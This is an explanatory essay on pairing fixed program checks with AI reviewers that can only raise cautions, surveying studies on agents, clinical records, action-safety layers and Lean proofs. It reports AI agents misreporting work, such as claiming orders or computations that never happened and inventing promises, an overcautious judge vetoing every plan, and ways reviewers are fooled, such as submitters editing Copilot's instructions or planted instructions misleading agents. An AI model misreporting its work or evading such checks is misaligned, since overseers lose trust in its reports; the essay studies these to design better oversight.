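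In the pilot, a small model worked on five hard questions, with most set-ups run twice. Agents without verification never produced an answer. Agents with fixed checks and no planning stage answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined to answer in the other two. But the second group also had a rule against repeating an action, which alone may explain much of the difference.

The judges' veto achieved little. In the one set-up that used judges, they produced one correction, while the fixed checks produced eight across three set-ups. One judge reviewed the agent's plans and rejected all five, repeatedly objecting that the plan didn't guarantee that two things would turn out to be the same. No plan can guarantee what a search will find, so rewriting it couldn't help, and the agent went ahead without a plan. That was probably lucky, since agents succeeded in one of 12 runs when they followed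 a plan and in 12 of 15 when they had none. But a judge that rejects every plan adds no signal, and this one's veto disabled the planning stage.

Most of this evidence supports letting programs give the binding verdicts, and they still do when the reviewer can only raise cautions. The argument is stronger for systems that run unattended. If neither a person nor an agent acts on the cautions, they change nothing, so the choice is between giving the reviewer a veto and saving the cost of running it.

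### What products and projects allow

The reviewer in Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for researchers, cannot block work. According to Anthropic's *The reviewer*, it rereads Claude's recent responses, the approved plan, the saved files and the record of what ran, and looks for claims that don't match, such as a result that Claude reports as computed when nothing ran. It doesn't rerun the analysis or judge whether the method suited the research question. A card in the conversation shows each finding with its evidence. Claude, the model under review, then either corrects the work or explains why the finding doesn't apply, and the user can see both the finding and the reply.

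The Rust Project's *Reviewing with LLMs*, a guide for people who work on the compiler for the Rust programming language, tells them to treat a model's review as advisory and not to rely on the model that wrote a change as its only reviewer. It also recommends using a linter, a program that checks code against fixed rules, wherever one can do the job. If a model would otherwise have to look for the same mistake repeatedly, the guide recommends asking it to write or configure a linter rule.

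Afoud and Wu reached the same conclusion. Their judge once caught an agent submitting a placeholder instead of an answer, and they then needed only three lines of code to catch that mistake automatically. A recurring caution can become a verifier check in this way. The check is binding and takes almost no compute to run.

By default, GitHub's Copilot leaves a "Comment" review, which is neither an approval nor a request for changes. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let it approve changes too. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), these approvals count towards the number required for merging. Copilot's approval doesn't change the result of a failed test, but it can replace the approval of a person who might have noticed what the tests missed. Administrators can limit Copilot's approvals to certain files, and any new commit cancels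 an approval.

### Limits in code

*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) tests a reviewer that runs after a set of fixed checks. The reviewer's prompt, which the paper reproduces, states that the checks have already covered format, permissions and hard constraints, and instructs the model to handle only what they can't decide. A model can fail to follow such an instruction, as Xu's models did. The position of an instruction can also matter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports four cases in which an agent kept trying to open files that it had no tools to open. An instruction to stop fixed two of them when it was placed below an older, contrary instruction, and all four when it was placed at the top and stated that it took priority.

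A limit in code doesn't depend on wording:

```
verdict = verifier(output)
cautions = reviewer(output, evidence)
if verdict == "pass":
    release(output, cautions)
```

The cautions go out with the output, but the condition for releasing it doesn't mention them.

A fixed output format can also keep the reviewer from giving a verdict. For example, a schema for cautions might have fields for location, defect, evidence and severity, but none for pass or fail. A format can also enforce some standards of evidence. The reviewer in *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) judges one requirement at a time and must return a reason, the numbers of the records it relies on, and a letter for satisfied, violated or unknown. If it cites no valid record, a program changes its answer to unknown. This check catches missing citations but not irrelevant ones.

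Neither measure helps if the reviewer can edit the code or approve it directly. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes a way to prevent this in workflows run by AI agents. The agent has no write access and can only request actions in a structured form, and a separate job with its own permissions carries out the permitted ones. A review on GitHub can comment, approve or request changes, and GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* recommends `allowed-events: [COMMENT]`, which permits only comments. Adding `REQUEST_CHANGES` would let the reviewer block a change.

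Findings from Anthropic's code reviewer don't block merges, because Anthropic's software always reports "neutral". Users have to trust that software rather than a permission setting, since the reviewer's app has write access to pull requests and checks to post its findings. Anthropic says the installation also grants permissions that other Claude features use.

### What the reviewer sees

Designers also restrict what the reviewer reads. In VReAct's full design, each judge sees the item under review and the specification it must meet, but never the agent's transcript. PROCTOR's Teacher starts fresh each round and sees only what the Orchestrator sends it, which never includes the cases set aside for testing.

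A caution-only system doesn't need these restrictions to protect its verdicts, but they may improve its cautions. A reviewer that reads the author's reasoning may adopt the author's mistake, and one that sees the verdict may repeat it, as Reviewer B did. However, the restrictions also remove context, and GPT-5 reviewed code better with context.

It also matters who can change the reviewer's instructions. According to GitHub, Copilot reads its custom instructions from the branch under review, so whoever submits a change can alter them in the same change. If Copilot can only comment, the worst outcome is that it overlooks a defect the tests had also missed. If it can approve, the submitter might get an undeserved approval. Claude Science is stricter, letting users add criteria for the reviewer but not remove or weaken the built-in checks.

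### When no review arrives

Reviews sometimes time out or come back unreadable, so a system needs a rule for these cases. When a reviewer can only raise cautions, a failed review leaves the verdict unchanged. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), which compares a model with a deterministic verifier on the same inputs, treats an unreadable answer as no flag and counts how often this happens. Anthropic's code reviewer follows a similar rule. If a review crashes or times out, the check still ends as "neutral", with no findings and no automatic retry.

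Kodus, which makes a reviewer called Kody, chose the opposite rule for its check. The check passes even when Kody has open suggestions, and fails only when the review couldn't run. A team that makes the check compulsory ensures that every change gets a review, but Kody's findings can't block a change unless the team turns on blocking for critical ones. Strictly speaking, a compulsory check still breaks the combination rule, because an outage can hold up a sound change.

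Teams can accidentally let an advisory reviewer block changes. Hyrax's risk rating is advisory and never fails a change, but Hyrax warns customers not to make it a required check. The tool posts no rating on changes it skips, so GitHub would hold those changes forever, waiting for one.

Retries also need a rule, because a system that repeats a request until it gets a particular answer has chosen that answer itself. Xu repeated a request only after a technical failure, such as a network error, and never because of what the model had answered.

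Whichever rule a system follows, its records should distinguish "no cautions" from "no review". If a crashed review looks the same as a clean one, people will trust the output more than they should. In the invented example, a passed output that Reviewer A read and didn't flag has a 2.2% chance of being defective, while one that A never read has a 5% chance. Le and colleagues make a similar distinction when they test code by attacking it. Their system reports "no-evidence" instead of "secure" if no attack yields usable evidence.

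## Reviewers on properties a program can decide

Some defects are matters of fact, such as a missing field or two entries with the same identifier. If a program always detects such a defect correctly, a reviewer can't add signal, however high its recall. Experiments on these defects are still useful because they measure how much noise a redundant reviewer adds and how often a rule that looks exact makes mistakes.

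### High recall without added signal

Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, tested both kinds of check on argument graphs, which break a text into statements and record which statements support or attack others. They took handmade graphs of 112 short texts and produced 404 copies, each with one planted defect. The verifier was a program that checks the required fields, follows the links and confirms that every statement appears in the source text. The reviewer was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, which read every graph three times.

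| Planted defect | Copies | Reviewer flagged it in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Required field missing | 111 | 93% |
| Two items with the same identifier | 111 | 100% |
| Link to an item that doesn't exist | 112 | 100% |
| Statements that support each other in a circle | 70 | 97% |

The program caught all 404 defects, but that was guaranteed, since Bąba and Chudziak kept only defects that the program classified as the intended kind, discarding one. The reviewer found cycles about as well as it spotted missing fields, even though finding a cycle requires following a chain of links. However, the graphs had only three to ten nodes, and other researchers have found that models do worse at such tasks on larger graphs.

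The reviewer did worse on the 112 sound graphs. It objected to the structure of 11 of them (9.8%), and on 6.2% its verdict changed between identical runs. The program objected to none and took about a millisecond per graph, while the reviewer took nearly three seconds. The reviewer objected more often to graphs with exceptions, which are statements that block an argument. It sometimes treated an exception as support for the argument, even though its prompt explained the convention.

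If this reviewer read only graphs that the program had passed, all its cautions about these four defects would be false. But it also made 218 objections to the arguments' schemes, which are patterns of reasoning such as an appeal to an expert. Bąba and Chudziak left these objections out of the error count. The human annotators hadn't recorded schemes, so the researchers filled them in mechanically, and the reviewer's objections were largely correct. The program had accepted all of these graphs. The reviewer's useful cautions were therefore about schemes, the only part of the graphs that no rule covered.

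### What the reviewer could read

A reviewer's recall also depends on whether the defect is in the text it receives. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation*, Nam, Jeong and Kim (2026) describe a toolkit for writing medical papers with AI that includes 21 fixed checks, called gates. They planted 27 defects, one at a time, in copies of three AI-written manuscripts and a small test file. The gates caught all 27 and raised none of the corresponding alarms on the clean versions. A language model given a single general prompt to list every problem caught 11.

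| Planted defect | Number | Reviewer caught |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a style convention | 9 | 1 |
| Reporting guideline named without the one it extends | 6 | 5 |
| Fault in the analysis code | 5 | 1 |
| Citation fault | 3 | 1 |
| Numbers that don't add up | 2 | 1 |
| Conclusion too strong for the study design | 1 | 1 |
| Promised analysis missing | 1 | 1 |

Seven of these defects weren't in the manuscript text, which was all the reviewer read. The five code faults, such as a file path that works on only one computer, were in the analysis scripts. Two of the citation faults, a duplicate entry and a placeholder page number, were in the reference file. The reviewer had almost no chance of finding these seven, although it did catch one code fault, a missing random seed. The nine style breaches were visible but included some, such as too many em dashes, that a reviewer without the style rules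 has little reason to report.

The reviewer had enough information to identify the remaining 11 defects, and it caught nine. So the overall result of 27 against 11 mostly reflects the information the reviewer was given. A reviewer with the scripts, the reference file and the style rules might have done much better, but Nam and colleagues didn't test one.

The gates' perfect score also deserves less weight, because the toolkit's developers chose defects that the gates were built to find, and Nam founded the company that develops the toolkit. The gates did find unplanted problems in the three manuscripts. For example, one study had examined people at a single point in time, but its conclusion used the language of prognosis. The gates also raised false alarms. One was written for a different table layout, so it wrongly reported that an analysis had left out a confounder (a factor that could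 distort the result). When the researchers ran the gates on their own paper, two more misfired. One of these looks for unjustified claims about prognosis, and it flagged the paper for discussing such claims.

### Two checks on identical inputs

*Signed but Not Safe* avoids the problem of unequal inputs. In its experiments, one AI agent reads a user's request and turns each requirement into a quotation plus a small logical rule, such as a limit on the sum of two settings. Other agents then choose the settings, and a program checks their decision against every rule. A second model, the shadow checker, receives exactly what the program receives. The system records the opinion of this caution-only reviewer but never acts on it.

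The main tests used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In runs where an attacker planted misleading instructions for the agents, 61 decisions broke one of the user's requirements. The program flagged 48 of them (79%), and the checker flagged 36 (59%). In runs without an attacker, the checker wrongly flagged 12 more of the 28 sound decisions than the program did.

The reported significance test implies that the checker caught none of the 13 bad decisions that the program missed, and so added no signal. That test, the exact McNemar test, counts only the cases on which the two checks disagree. The program caught 12 more bad decisions than the checker, so the disagreements could have split 12 to 0, 13 to 1 and so on. A split of 12 to 0 gives a p-value of 0.0005, while 13 to 1 gives 0.0018. The study reports a value below 0.001, which only the 12 to 0 split can produce.

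Neither check could detect errors in the first agent's list of rules, because both relied on it. The program applies the rules exactly, so it misses a violation only when the agent has written a rule wrongly or left it out. When the researchers replaced the agent's list with a correct one, no bad decision got through. The checker could have found the errors only by comparing the list with the user's request, which it wasn't given. A reviewer that made this comparison might have added signal that this one couldn't.

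The checker's false alarms may also come from a weakness specific to Qwen3-8B. With two somewhat larger models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, the program and the checker had almost the same false-alarm rate. In the relevant runs, gpt-oss-20b made only four bad decisions and gemma-4-12b only 11, too few to compare recall.

### Fixed checks against three model judges

The studies so far used only one model at a time as a reviewer. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed checks with three model reviewers. It examined how language models explain memory bugs in C and C++ code, such as using a block of memory after the program has released it. The model under test fills in a structured record of the variables involved, each step that changes their state, the paths through the code, and the model's conclusion. An auditing system called VERA then checks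 the record in eight stages, most of which are ordinary code.

The researchers planted 2,768 errors in such records. For comparison, a model judge received the same records and instructions for the same eight stages. The table covers the six stages that VERA handles entirely or mainly with fixed checks. Each cell gives the range of recall across five types of bug, with the range of false-alarm rates in brackets.

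| What the stage checks | Fixed check | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All variables and operations listed | 53–68% (0%) | 53–75% (3–15%) | 69–79% (17–30%) | 98–100% (0–2%) |
| Every path declared | 100% (0%) | 68–75% (0–3%) | 42–64% (6–16%) | 99–100% (9–26%) |
| No reliance on code that never runs | 44–91% (0%) | 20–35% (0%) | 22–55% (1–5%) | 100% (15–22%) |
| No steps left out | 59–71% (0%) | 10–44% (2–11%) | 63–79% (19–35%) | 94–100% (0–1%) |
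| State changes correct | 100% (1–5%) | 0–50% (5–16%) | 62–91% (12–38%) | 100% (0–1%) |
| Conclusion matches the reasoning | 100% (0–2%) | 86–100% (0%) | 75–94% (4–10%) | 89–100% (14–19%) |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were mostly worse than the fixed checks. GPT-4.1 missed many errors, and DeepSeek-V3 raised many false alarms. Some false alarms had no basis. For example, GPT-4.1 objected to a state change when reviewing a correct record, but the change appeared in neither the record nor the code.

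Mistral Large did far better. Hu and colleagues attribute its high recall to flagging too much, which fits the three stages where its false-alarm rate reached 19% to 26%, but not the other three. In two of those, where the task was to notice unlisted operations or missing steps, Mistral caught nearly every planted error with almost no false alarms, while the fixed checks missed between 29% and 47%. Mistral's recall was at least 28 points higher in both stages, so it added signal even on properties that look like routine bookkeeping: at least 28 of every 100 planted errors were ones that it caught and the fixed check missed.

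The fixed checks count explicit calls to known functions such as `malloc` and `free`, which reserve and release memory. If an operation is hidden inside another function, they give a warning instead of a fail. Hu and colleagues designed them this way, accepting lower recall in return for almost no false alarms.

Planted errors may still favour a program, because a program inserted them into fields that a program can read. To address this, Hu and colleagues had the three judge models list every flaw they could find in 3,000 unaltered records. Nearly all of the 41,365 complaints fell into the categories VERA checks. This suggests the categories are realistic, but not that the planted errors are as hard to spot as natural ones.

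In another test, a model judge read free-form explanations and found no error in 86.8% of the cases where VERA's fixed checks had flagged the structured record. As in the comparison on clinical manuscripts, the judge and the program read different documents, so some of the errors may have appeared only in the record, which the judge did not see.

### Rules that miss and rules that misfire

A program can also fail to apply a good rule because it can't find the value to check. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) asked four models 528 questions about chemicals and materials. Their verifier uses text patterns to pull values out of each answer and checks them against reference databases. They compared this verifier with a model judge that had no tools, and with a method that asks the original model the same question eight times and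 flags the answer if the replies mostly disagree.

| | Molecular formula: precision | Molecular formula: recall | Formation energy: precision | Formation energy: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed checker | 51% | 92% | 55% | 31% |
| Model judge | 86% | 71% | 53% | 53% |
| Repeated samples | 40% | 85% | 36% | 67% |

The fixed checker had high recall on molecular formulas, though only about half of its flags were right. It caught fewer than a third of the errors in formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. The judge caught more than half of these errors with nearly the same precision, and repeated sampling caught two thirds with lower precision. The databases contain the energies, but the checker has to recognise a number in running text and link it to the right compound. In an extreme case, Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of its molecular formulas wrong, and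 the checker caught almost none of those errors because the formulas used subscript characters it couldn't read.

Polat and colleagues then combined the methods by running the fixed checker first and using repeated sampling only on the answers it hadn't flagged. Recall on formation energy rose from 19% to about 94%, but the models' revisions didn't make the answers more accurate. One reason is that the extra flags carried little information. Sampling flagged 94% of the energies Claude Sonnet 5 gave, including 94% of the correct ones. Like the small Llama model in Mohammadi's test, it achieved high recall by flagging nearly everything.

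The other reason is that these flags came without an answer. When the fixed checker flags a value, it also supplies the correct one from the database. Polat and colleagues show why this matters with a formula for the error rate after correction:

e₁ = e₀(1 − dr) + (1 − e₀)fb

Here e₀ is the error rate before correction, d is the share of wrong answers that the check flags, and r is the share of those that the model then corrects. For correct answers, f is the share that the check flags, and b is the share of those that the model then makes wrong. On molecular formulas, e₀ was 22%, d was 82% and r was 97%, and the model rarely made correct answers wrong. The formula therefore predicts an error rate of 4.5% after correction, and the observed rate was 4%. When given the database value, models corrected 80% to 97% of flagged errors, depending on the property. When repeated sampling flagged the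 answers, only 46% of the revised answers were correct.

A rule can also count correct answers as errors. The verifier at first flagged 116 answers about band gaps, a property that determines how well a material conducts electricity, but 107 of them were correct. The models had given measured values, while the database held computed ones, which are 1 to 2 electronvolts too low. Once the researchers accepted either kind of value, the error rate on band gaps fell from 34.6% to zero.

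Sometimes nobody has written the rule. In a second test by Bąba and Chudziak, Gemini filled in the details of each argument graph. The schema listed the allowed values for three of the fields, and Gemini always used a listed value. For the scheme field, the schema accepted any text, and only the instructions asked for a scheme from a standard classification. Gemini entered something that wasn't a scheme in 24 of the 112 graphs (21%), such as "undercutter_argument", which names a way of attacking an argument.

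The program couldn't detect these entries because it had no list to compare them with. Bąba and Chudziak say that the reviewer couldn't either, because nobody had given it a criterion. But they never ran the reviewer on these graphs, and it might have caught some, since it made 218 complaints about schemes in the first test. Adding the list of schemes to the schema would let the program catch them all.

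### Who sorts the criteria

Someone has to decide which criteria go to a program and which to a model. *Not Self-Decidable* gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgment. If a designer gives the materiality check to a program, it might pass every disclosure that mentions any conflict. A team can sort a short list of criteria by hand, but an agent that must obey thousands of regulatory rules may have to rely on a model to sort them.

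The study tested whether models can choose correctly between a program and a judge for 832 conditions, including some from the EU AI Act and guidance for US brokers. Its four main models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and two versions of Claude, all well behind today's best. They agreed almost perfectly on easy cases, but on text from regulations, two chose a program too often and two chose a judge too often.

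Of the 73 conditions from the credit agent mentioned earlier, 24 needed judgment. All four models wrongly assigned some of these to a program, from 29% (Claude Opus) to 71% (GPT-4o), and a small reasoning model tested later assigned 92%. These conditions look mechanical because they name data fields. For example, one forbids the agent to set `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent. A program can easily read that field, but the agent writes it, so the check would only show what the agent had claimed.

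Because the models erred together, agreement between them offered limited protection. All four said that a program could settle 41 of the conditions, and they were wrong about seven. The study therefore proposes a method called COVER, which uses the models' agreement only to decide which conditions to try first. A model then writes the actual check, and COVER accepts it if it passes four tests:

- The check does more than hand the whole question back to a model.
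- It reads only fields that the agent can't write.
- Its result changes when someone changes the value of a field.
- Its result stays the same when the record is reworded.

The third test, the intervention, rules out checks that return the same answer whatever the facts are. None of the tests relies on a model's opinion. The researchers had first tried accepting a check if it agreed with a model judge, but a check can reproduce a judge's answers, including the wrong ones, even on a question that needs judgment.

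COVER accepted 20 conditions and was right about 17 of them, a precision of 85%. It also rejected five of the seven conditions that the models had unanimously got wrong. But a program could settle 67% of the 73 conditions, so picking conditions at random would give about 67% precision. With only 20 cases, COVER's true precision could be anywhere from 64% to 95%, so it may be no better than random. It also automated only 27% of the conditions, compared with 56% for unanimous agreement, and the test used only 36 invented records.

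The rates at which models over-claimed are also uncertain, with margins about 35 points wide, and they depend on how the conditions are labeled. The credit agent's own rule set labels 20 of the 24 judgment conditions as needing both a program and a judge. If those 20 count as conditions that a program can settle, only four judgment conditions remain. GPT-4o got three of the four wrong, and Claude Opus got one wrong. On 53 whole rules for brokers, sorted by hand, the models mostly made the opposite mistake. They sent a judge 45% to 85% of the rules that a program could settle, and over-claimed on only 3% to 18% of the others.

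*Not Self-Decidable* assumes that each condition must go either to a program or to a judge. A caution-only system can send it to both. For example, the program would confirm that the consent field is filled in, and the reviewer could read the conversation and warn that the customer never agreed. Wrongly assigning a condition to a program is then less harmful, because the reviewer still checks it. The drawback is more false cautions on conditions the program was already deciding correctly.

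## Reviewers on properties that depend on meaning or context

A program can confirm that a drug order contains a valid code, but it can't check whether the code is for the drug the doctor asked for unless someone has already given it the answer. A model-based reviewer can compare the order with the doctor's request, so it has more potential to add signal here than when checking for missing fields or duplicate identifiers.

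### Planted errors in health records

Ghafouri tested AI agents in a simulated health-record system, where they look up patients' test results and submit orders for drugs, tests and referrals. The study started from 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error. Three kinds of check then looked for the errors:

- A rule-based checker confirms, for example, that the agent chose the right patient and looked up the required test results before ordering.
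- Six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) each read the run and judge whether it is safe. The table counts a fault as caught if a majority of them flagged it.
- The benchmark's own grader compares answers with a key and applies rules written for each kind of task to the orders.

| Planted fault | Number | Checker | Majority of models | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
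| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Test result ignored | 60 | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Required test result never looked up | 38 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 70% | 35% | 100% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Wrong code | 60 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| All faults | 416 | 71% | 87% | 91% |

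The checker passed 120 of the faulty runs. The models caught all 102 of those with a wrong code or unit and a few of the 18 with a misreported value, so the checker and models together caught 97% of faulty runs. The checker missed all the wrong codes because each was a real code for some other test, drug or referral, and finding the error requires comparing the code with the request.

The grader, however, missed only the skipped lookups, which the checker caught. Together the two programs caught all 416 faults, so the models would have added nothing to them. But the grader needs each task's requirements in advance, and a hospital doesn't have those for its patients, so the 97% is more relevant to real use.

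### What the models had to see

Models that read only the task and the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs. When a fault left the answer unchanged, they flagged the faulty copy no more often than the original. Showing them the agent's actions helped, but they still flagged about 40% of correct runs. Adding the record system's replies cut that rate to 7% and raised paired discrimination (the flag rate on faulty copies minus the rate on their originals) by 0.39. Different instructions changed paired discrimination by at most 0.10.

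Showing reviewers the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it lowered paired discrimination on misreported values by 0.18, possibly because the reasoning made the false value look better supported. This is some evidence for hiding the agent's reasoning from reviewers while still showing them the raw record.

In a sample of 40 "safe" verdicts that models gave to runs with misreported values, nine had explanations that included the contradiction between the value and the record. A system that kept only the verdicts would lose those nine findings. Asking a caution-only reviewer to list every contradiction might recover some of them, because it doesn't have to decide whether a run is safe, but Ghafouri didn't test this.

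Combining all six models raised paired discrimination only slightly, from 0.81 for the best single model to about 0.85, because their errors largely overlapped. MedGemma, a model tuned for medicine, did worse than the general model of the same size. It missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other models missed none.

### Precision in real use

If 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of the best model's warnings would be right. If 5% were faulty and the model read every run, 63% would be right. But if the checker went first and stopped 71% of those faulty runs, about 1.5% of the remaining runs would be faulty. If the model's error rates stayed the same, about a third of its warnings would then be right. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a fault can cause, and a wrong drug code can cause a lot.

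These figures come from one simulated system with short tasks and a single error per run. No clinician reviewed the severity ratings, and 32 of the 34 correct runs with medication orders were scripted rather than produced by an agent. Ghafouri included a run as correct only if it passed the checker, so the checker's false-alarm rate on those runs is necessarily zero. The checker flagged nine of the 587 unaltered agent runs that the grader had accepted. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the test result that would justify that decision.

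### Invented promises at a support desk

The rules in Mohammadi's support-desk test missed every repeated lookup and every invented promise. Only the invented promises depend on meaning, because catching one requires understanding the sentence and checking whether anything in the run supports it.

The step-checking model caught all the repeated lookups but only nine of the 50 promises. Taking the majority verdict from three of its runs tripled the cost and caught only eight promises. A model that read only the reply flagged half of the promises, but it also flagged many of the original replies, so its paired discrimination on promises was 0.16.

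Even the nine promises it caught make the step-checking model look more capable than it was. Mohammadi used four invented sentences. The model caught one of them, an apology with a voucher, all eight times it appeared, but caught only one of the 42 appearances of the other three. One reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", though no subscription appeared in the run. The model went through all six steps and concluded with 92% confidence that the agent had followed the procedure. In 11 of its 41 misses, it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it.

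So almost all the signal this reviewer added came from a fault that a program could also catch, and the later rule about the order of tool calls did catch it. The clinical models were weakest at a similar task, comparing the agent's report with the record. Using a separate prompt only to check whether the evidence supports each claim in the reply might work better, but neither study tested this.

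The model's instructions also matter. When Mohammadi showed the model every step but asked only whether the reply was sound, it caught six of the 50 repeated lookups instead of all 50. Instructions made much less difference in Ghafouri's clinical study, but all of them asked about the whole run.

Mohammadi also had a model run the support desk for 60 cases. The rules and a check on the outcome found 13 bad runs, and the step-checking model flagged six of them. The seven it missed all ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution. It had done much better on planted faults of the same type, where the agent stops too early, catching 44 of 50. Among the 47 runs that the rules passed, it flagged four, all for repeating a call, while the later rule flagged 27. Nobody has labelled those runs for the two missing fault types, so it's unclear whether the step-checking model or the later rule is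 more accurate.

### Actions whose danger depends on intent

*AgentTrust* describes a safety layer that checks each action an AI agent proposes, such as a command or a database query, before it runs. The layer can allow the action, allow it with a warning, hold it for human review or block it. A text pattern can catch dangerous actions that have a recognisable signature, such as a command that wipes a disk, but whether other actions are dangerous depends on intent. An agent that sends data to an outside server may be reporting routine measurements or leaking customer records, and a pattern that stops the leak will often stop the report too.

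The system's 170 fixed rules gave the right verdict on 95.4% of 630 actions from the project's earlier benchmarks. They scored 48.1% on a new set of 189 actions, about half of them in intent-dependent categories. In the new set, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions and flagged 22% of the harmless ones. The three strongest models, judging the same actions without the rules, scored between 83.6% and 85.2%, and two weaker models scored 75.7% and 69.8%.

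*AgentTrust* argues that no amount of rule-writing could close this gap. To test this, the project added rules for cloud and software-build systems, which raised the score from 48% to 56%. The paper labels five categories as intent-dependent. Accuracy didn't change in three of them, including databases, but it rose by 12 and 13 points in the other two. Rules about cloud systems were also unlikely to help much with databases. The experiment shows that these particular rules weren't enough to close the gap, but it doesn't show that no rules could.

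The paper also gives pairs in which the harmful and harmless commands are identical, character for character. A model that reads only the command can't tell them apart either. It needs context, such as what the user asked the agent to do.

### Letting the model speak only when confident

On the 630 familiar actions, the rules beat every model judging alone, but combining them worked best. The rules ran first, and a model could then make a verdict more severe only if its stated confidence passed a threshold. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, missed threats fell from 6.1% to 0.9% (from 21 to 3 of 344), while the false-alarm rate stayed at 2.1%. That was the best result among four models, and the project set the thresholds by hand for each provider, so a new deployment might not do as well.

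An earlier version of the system consulted its model on every action that the rules didn't block, and kept the more severe verdict. False alarms rose from 2.3% to 9.0%, and accuracy fell to 88.0%. That version also used a weaker family of models, so the confidence threshold may not explain all of the later improvement.

A model that can only add severity can't undo the rules' false alarms. On the 189 unfamiliar actions, this arrangement scored about 78%, below the 85% that the best model achieved alone. *AgentTrust* therefore lets the model decide on actions that look unlike those the rules were written for.

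The system also learns from its model's verdicts. When the model catches a threat with a fixed signature, the system turns that signature into a rule. In a simulation, this cut the share of actions needing the model from 50% to 44%. The method doesn't work for cases that depend on intent. Reusing the verdict on the most similar past action was right only about 58% of the time, because the closest match to a harmful action is often a harmless one. Showing the model past cases as examples worked better, raising accuracy from 70% to 84%, but only when the system limited its stored verdicts to those on which two models agreed.

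### Does the design rule out blocking harmless actions?

*AgentTrust* reports that its system blocked no harmless actions in a simulation of 45,000 actions and presents this as a guarantee, but neither of the two designs the paper describes supports one. In one passage, the model can raise a verdict only as far as a warning or human review, so it can't block a harmless action, but the rules still can. In other passages, a sufficiently confident model can raise a verdict to a block, and the model decides the verdict itself on unfamiliar actions. The simulation result doesn't rule out that such a model would block a harmless action.

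The effective sample is also smaller than 45,000, because the simulation replayed recorded verdicts and the project's three test sets contain only about 380 different harmless actions. With zero blocks among 380, the true block rate could still be as high as 1%, even if future actions resemble the tested ones.

Human review is also more than a caution, because the action waits until somebody responds. In a system that runs overnight unattended, it works much like a block.

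### Proofs of the wrong theorem

Formal mathematics has the strictest verifiers, but a proof checker can't determine whether a formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, so experts had to vet the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes how the AI system Aristotle solved a formal version of a problem posed by Paul Erdős. That version was weaker than the problem Erdős intended, but nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. In *h1* (2026), a formal version of the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture left out a standard condition, which made it false.

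Such mistakes are common even when people write the statements. *ReForm* (2025) reports errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written statements in miniF2F and 38.5% of those in ProofNet, two widely used test sets.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how well models catch these errors. An AI agent translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, and 198 of the translations compiled. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded how well each of those matched the original, and a translation needed at least nine out of ten from both models to pass. Three people reviewed every translation that compiled but did not pass, and an expert checked a sample of those that GPT-5.2 had accepted, nearly all of which Gemini had also accepted.

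| | Translations | Wrong, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts, models object | 67 | 81% |
| Lean accepts, models accept | 131 | about 4% |

Roughly 30% of the translations that Lean accepted were wrong, even though Lean had worked perfectly. The models' opinion added a lot of signal, removing about 0.47 of the 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether each one was correct, compared with 0.07 bits for Reviewer A in the invented example.

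One of the wrong translations concerned sets of matrices that are closed under multiplication and inverses. Such a set should contain the identity matrix. But Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the formal conditions without containing the identity. GPT-5.2 gave this translation six out of ten. Gemini and one of the three human reviewers gave it full marks, which suggests these errors are hard to see.

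### Better translators make the same judge less useful

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 alone grade translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 flagged 54 of them. Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, and then GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed those 54 and found real translation errors in only four (7%). Most of the other flags were GPT-5.2's mistakes, and some came from defective statements in the textbook.

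Much of this drop occurs because precision falls as defects become rarer, as with Reviewer A's cautions. A judge that misses 10% of wrong translations and flags 10% of correct ones has a precision of 79% when 30% of translations are wrong, but 8% when 1% are.

The second review isn't fully independent, since Opus 5.5 was partly assessing its own translations. The review also missed about one in six errors in cases that people had already labelled. But Lean confirmed some of the judge's inconsistency by proving two translations equivalent in nine cases where GPT-5.2 had graded them differently.

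### Where model judges fail

Models have done much worse in other tests. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used longer problems, at postgraduate to research level, and asked experts to assess AI translations that Lean had accepted. The published percentages imply that the experts found 43 of 242 correct. A panel of three models, each voting three times, accepted 17 translations, of which only four (24%) were correct, compared with 17% of those it rejected. The panel's verdict was therefore very weak evidence of whether a translation was correct. Rejecting every translation would have matched the experts more often than the panel did.

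The length and complexity of the reference solutions probably explain part of the difference from Zhang and colleagues' result. Each contains several supporting definitions, and an error in any of them can change the meaning of the theorem. On ProofNet's shorter statements, the same panel accepted 89% of the correct translations.

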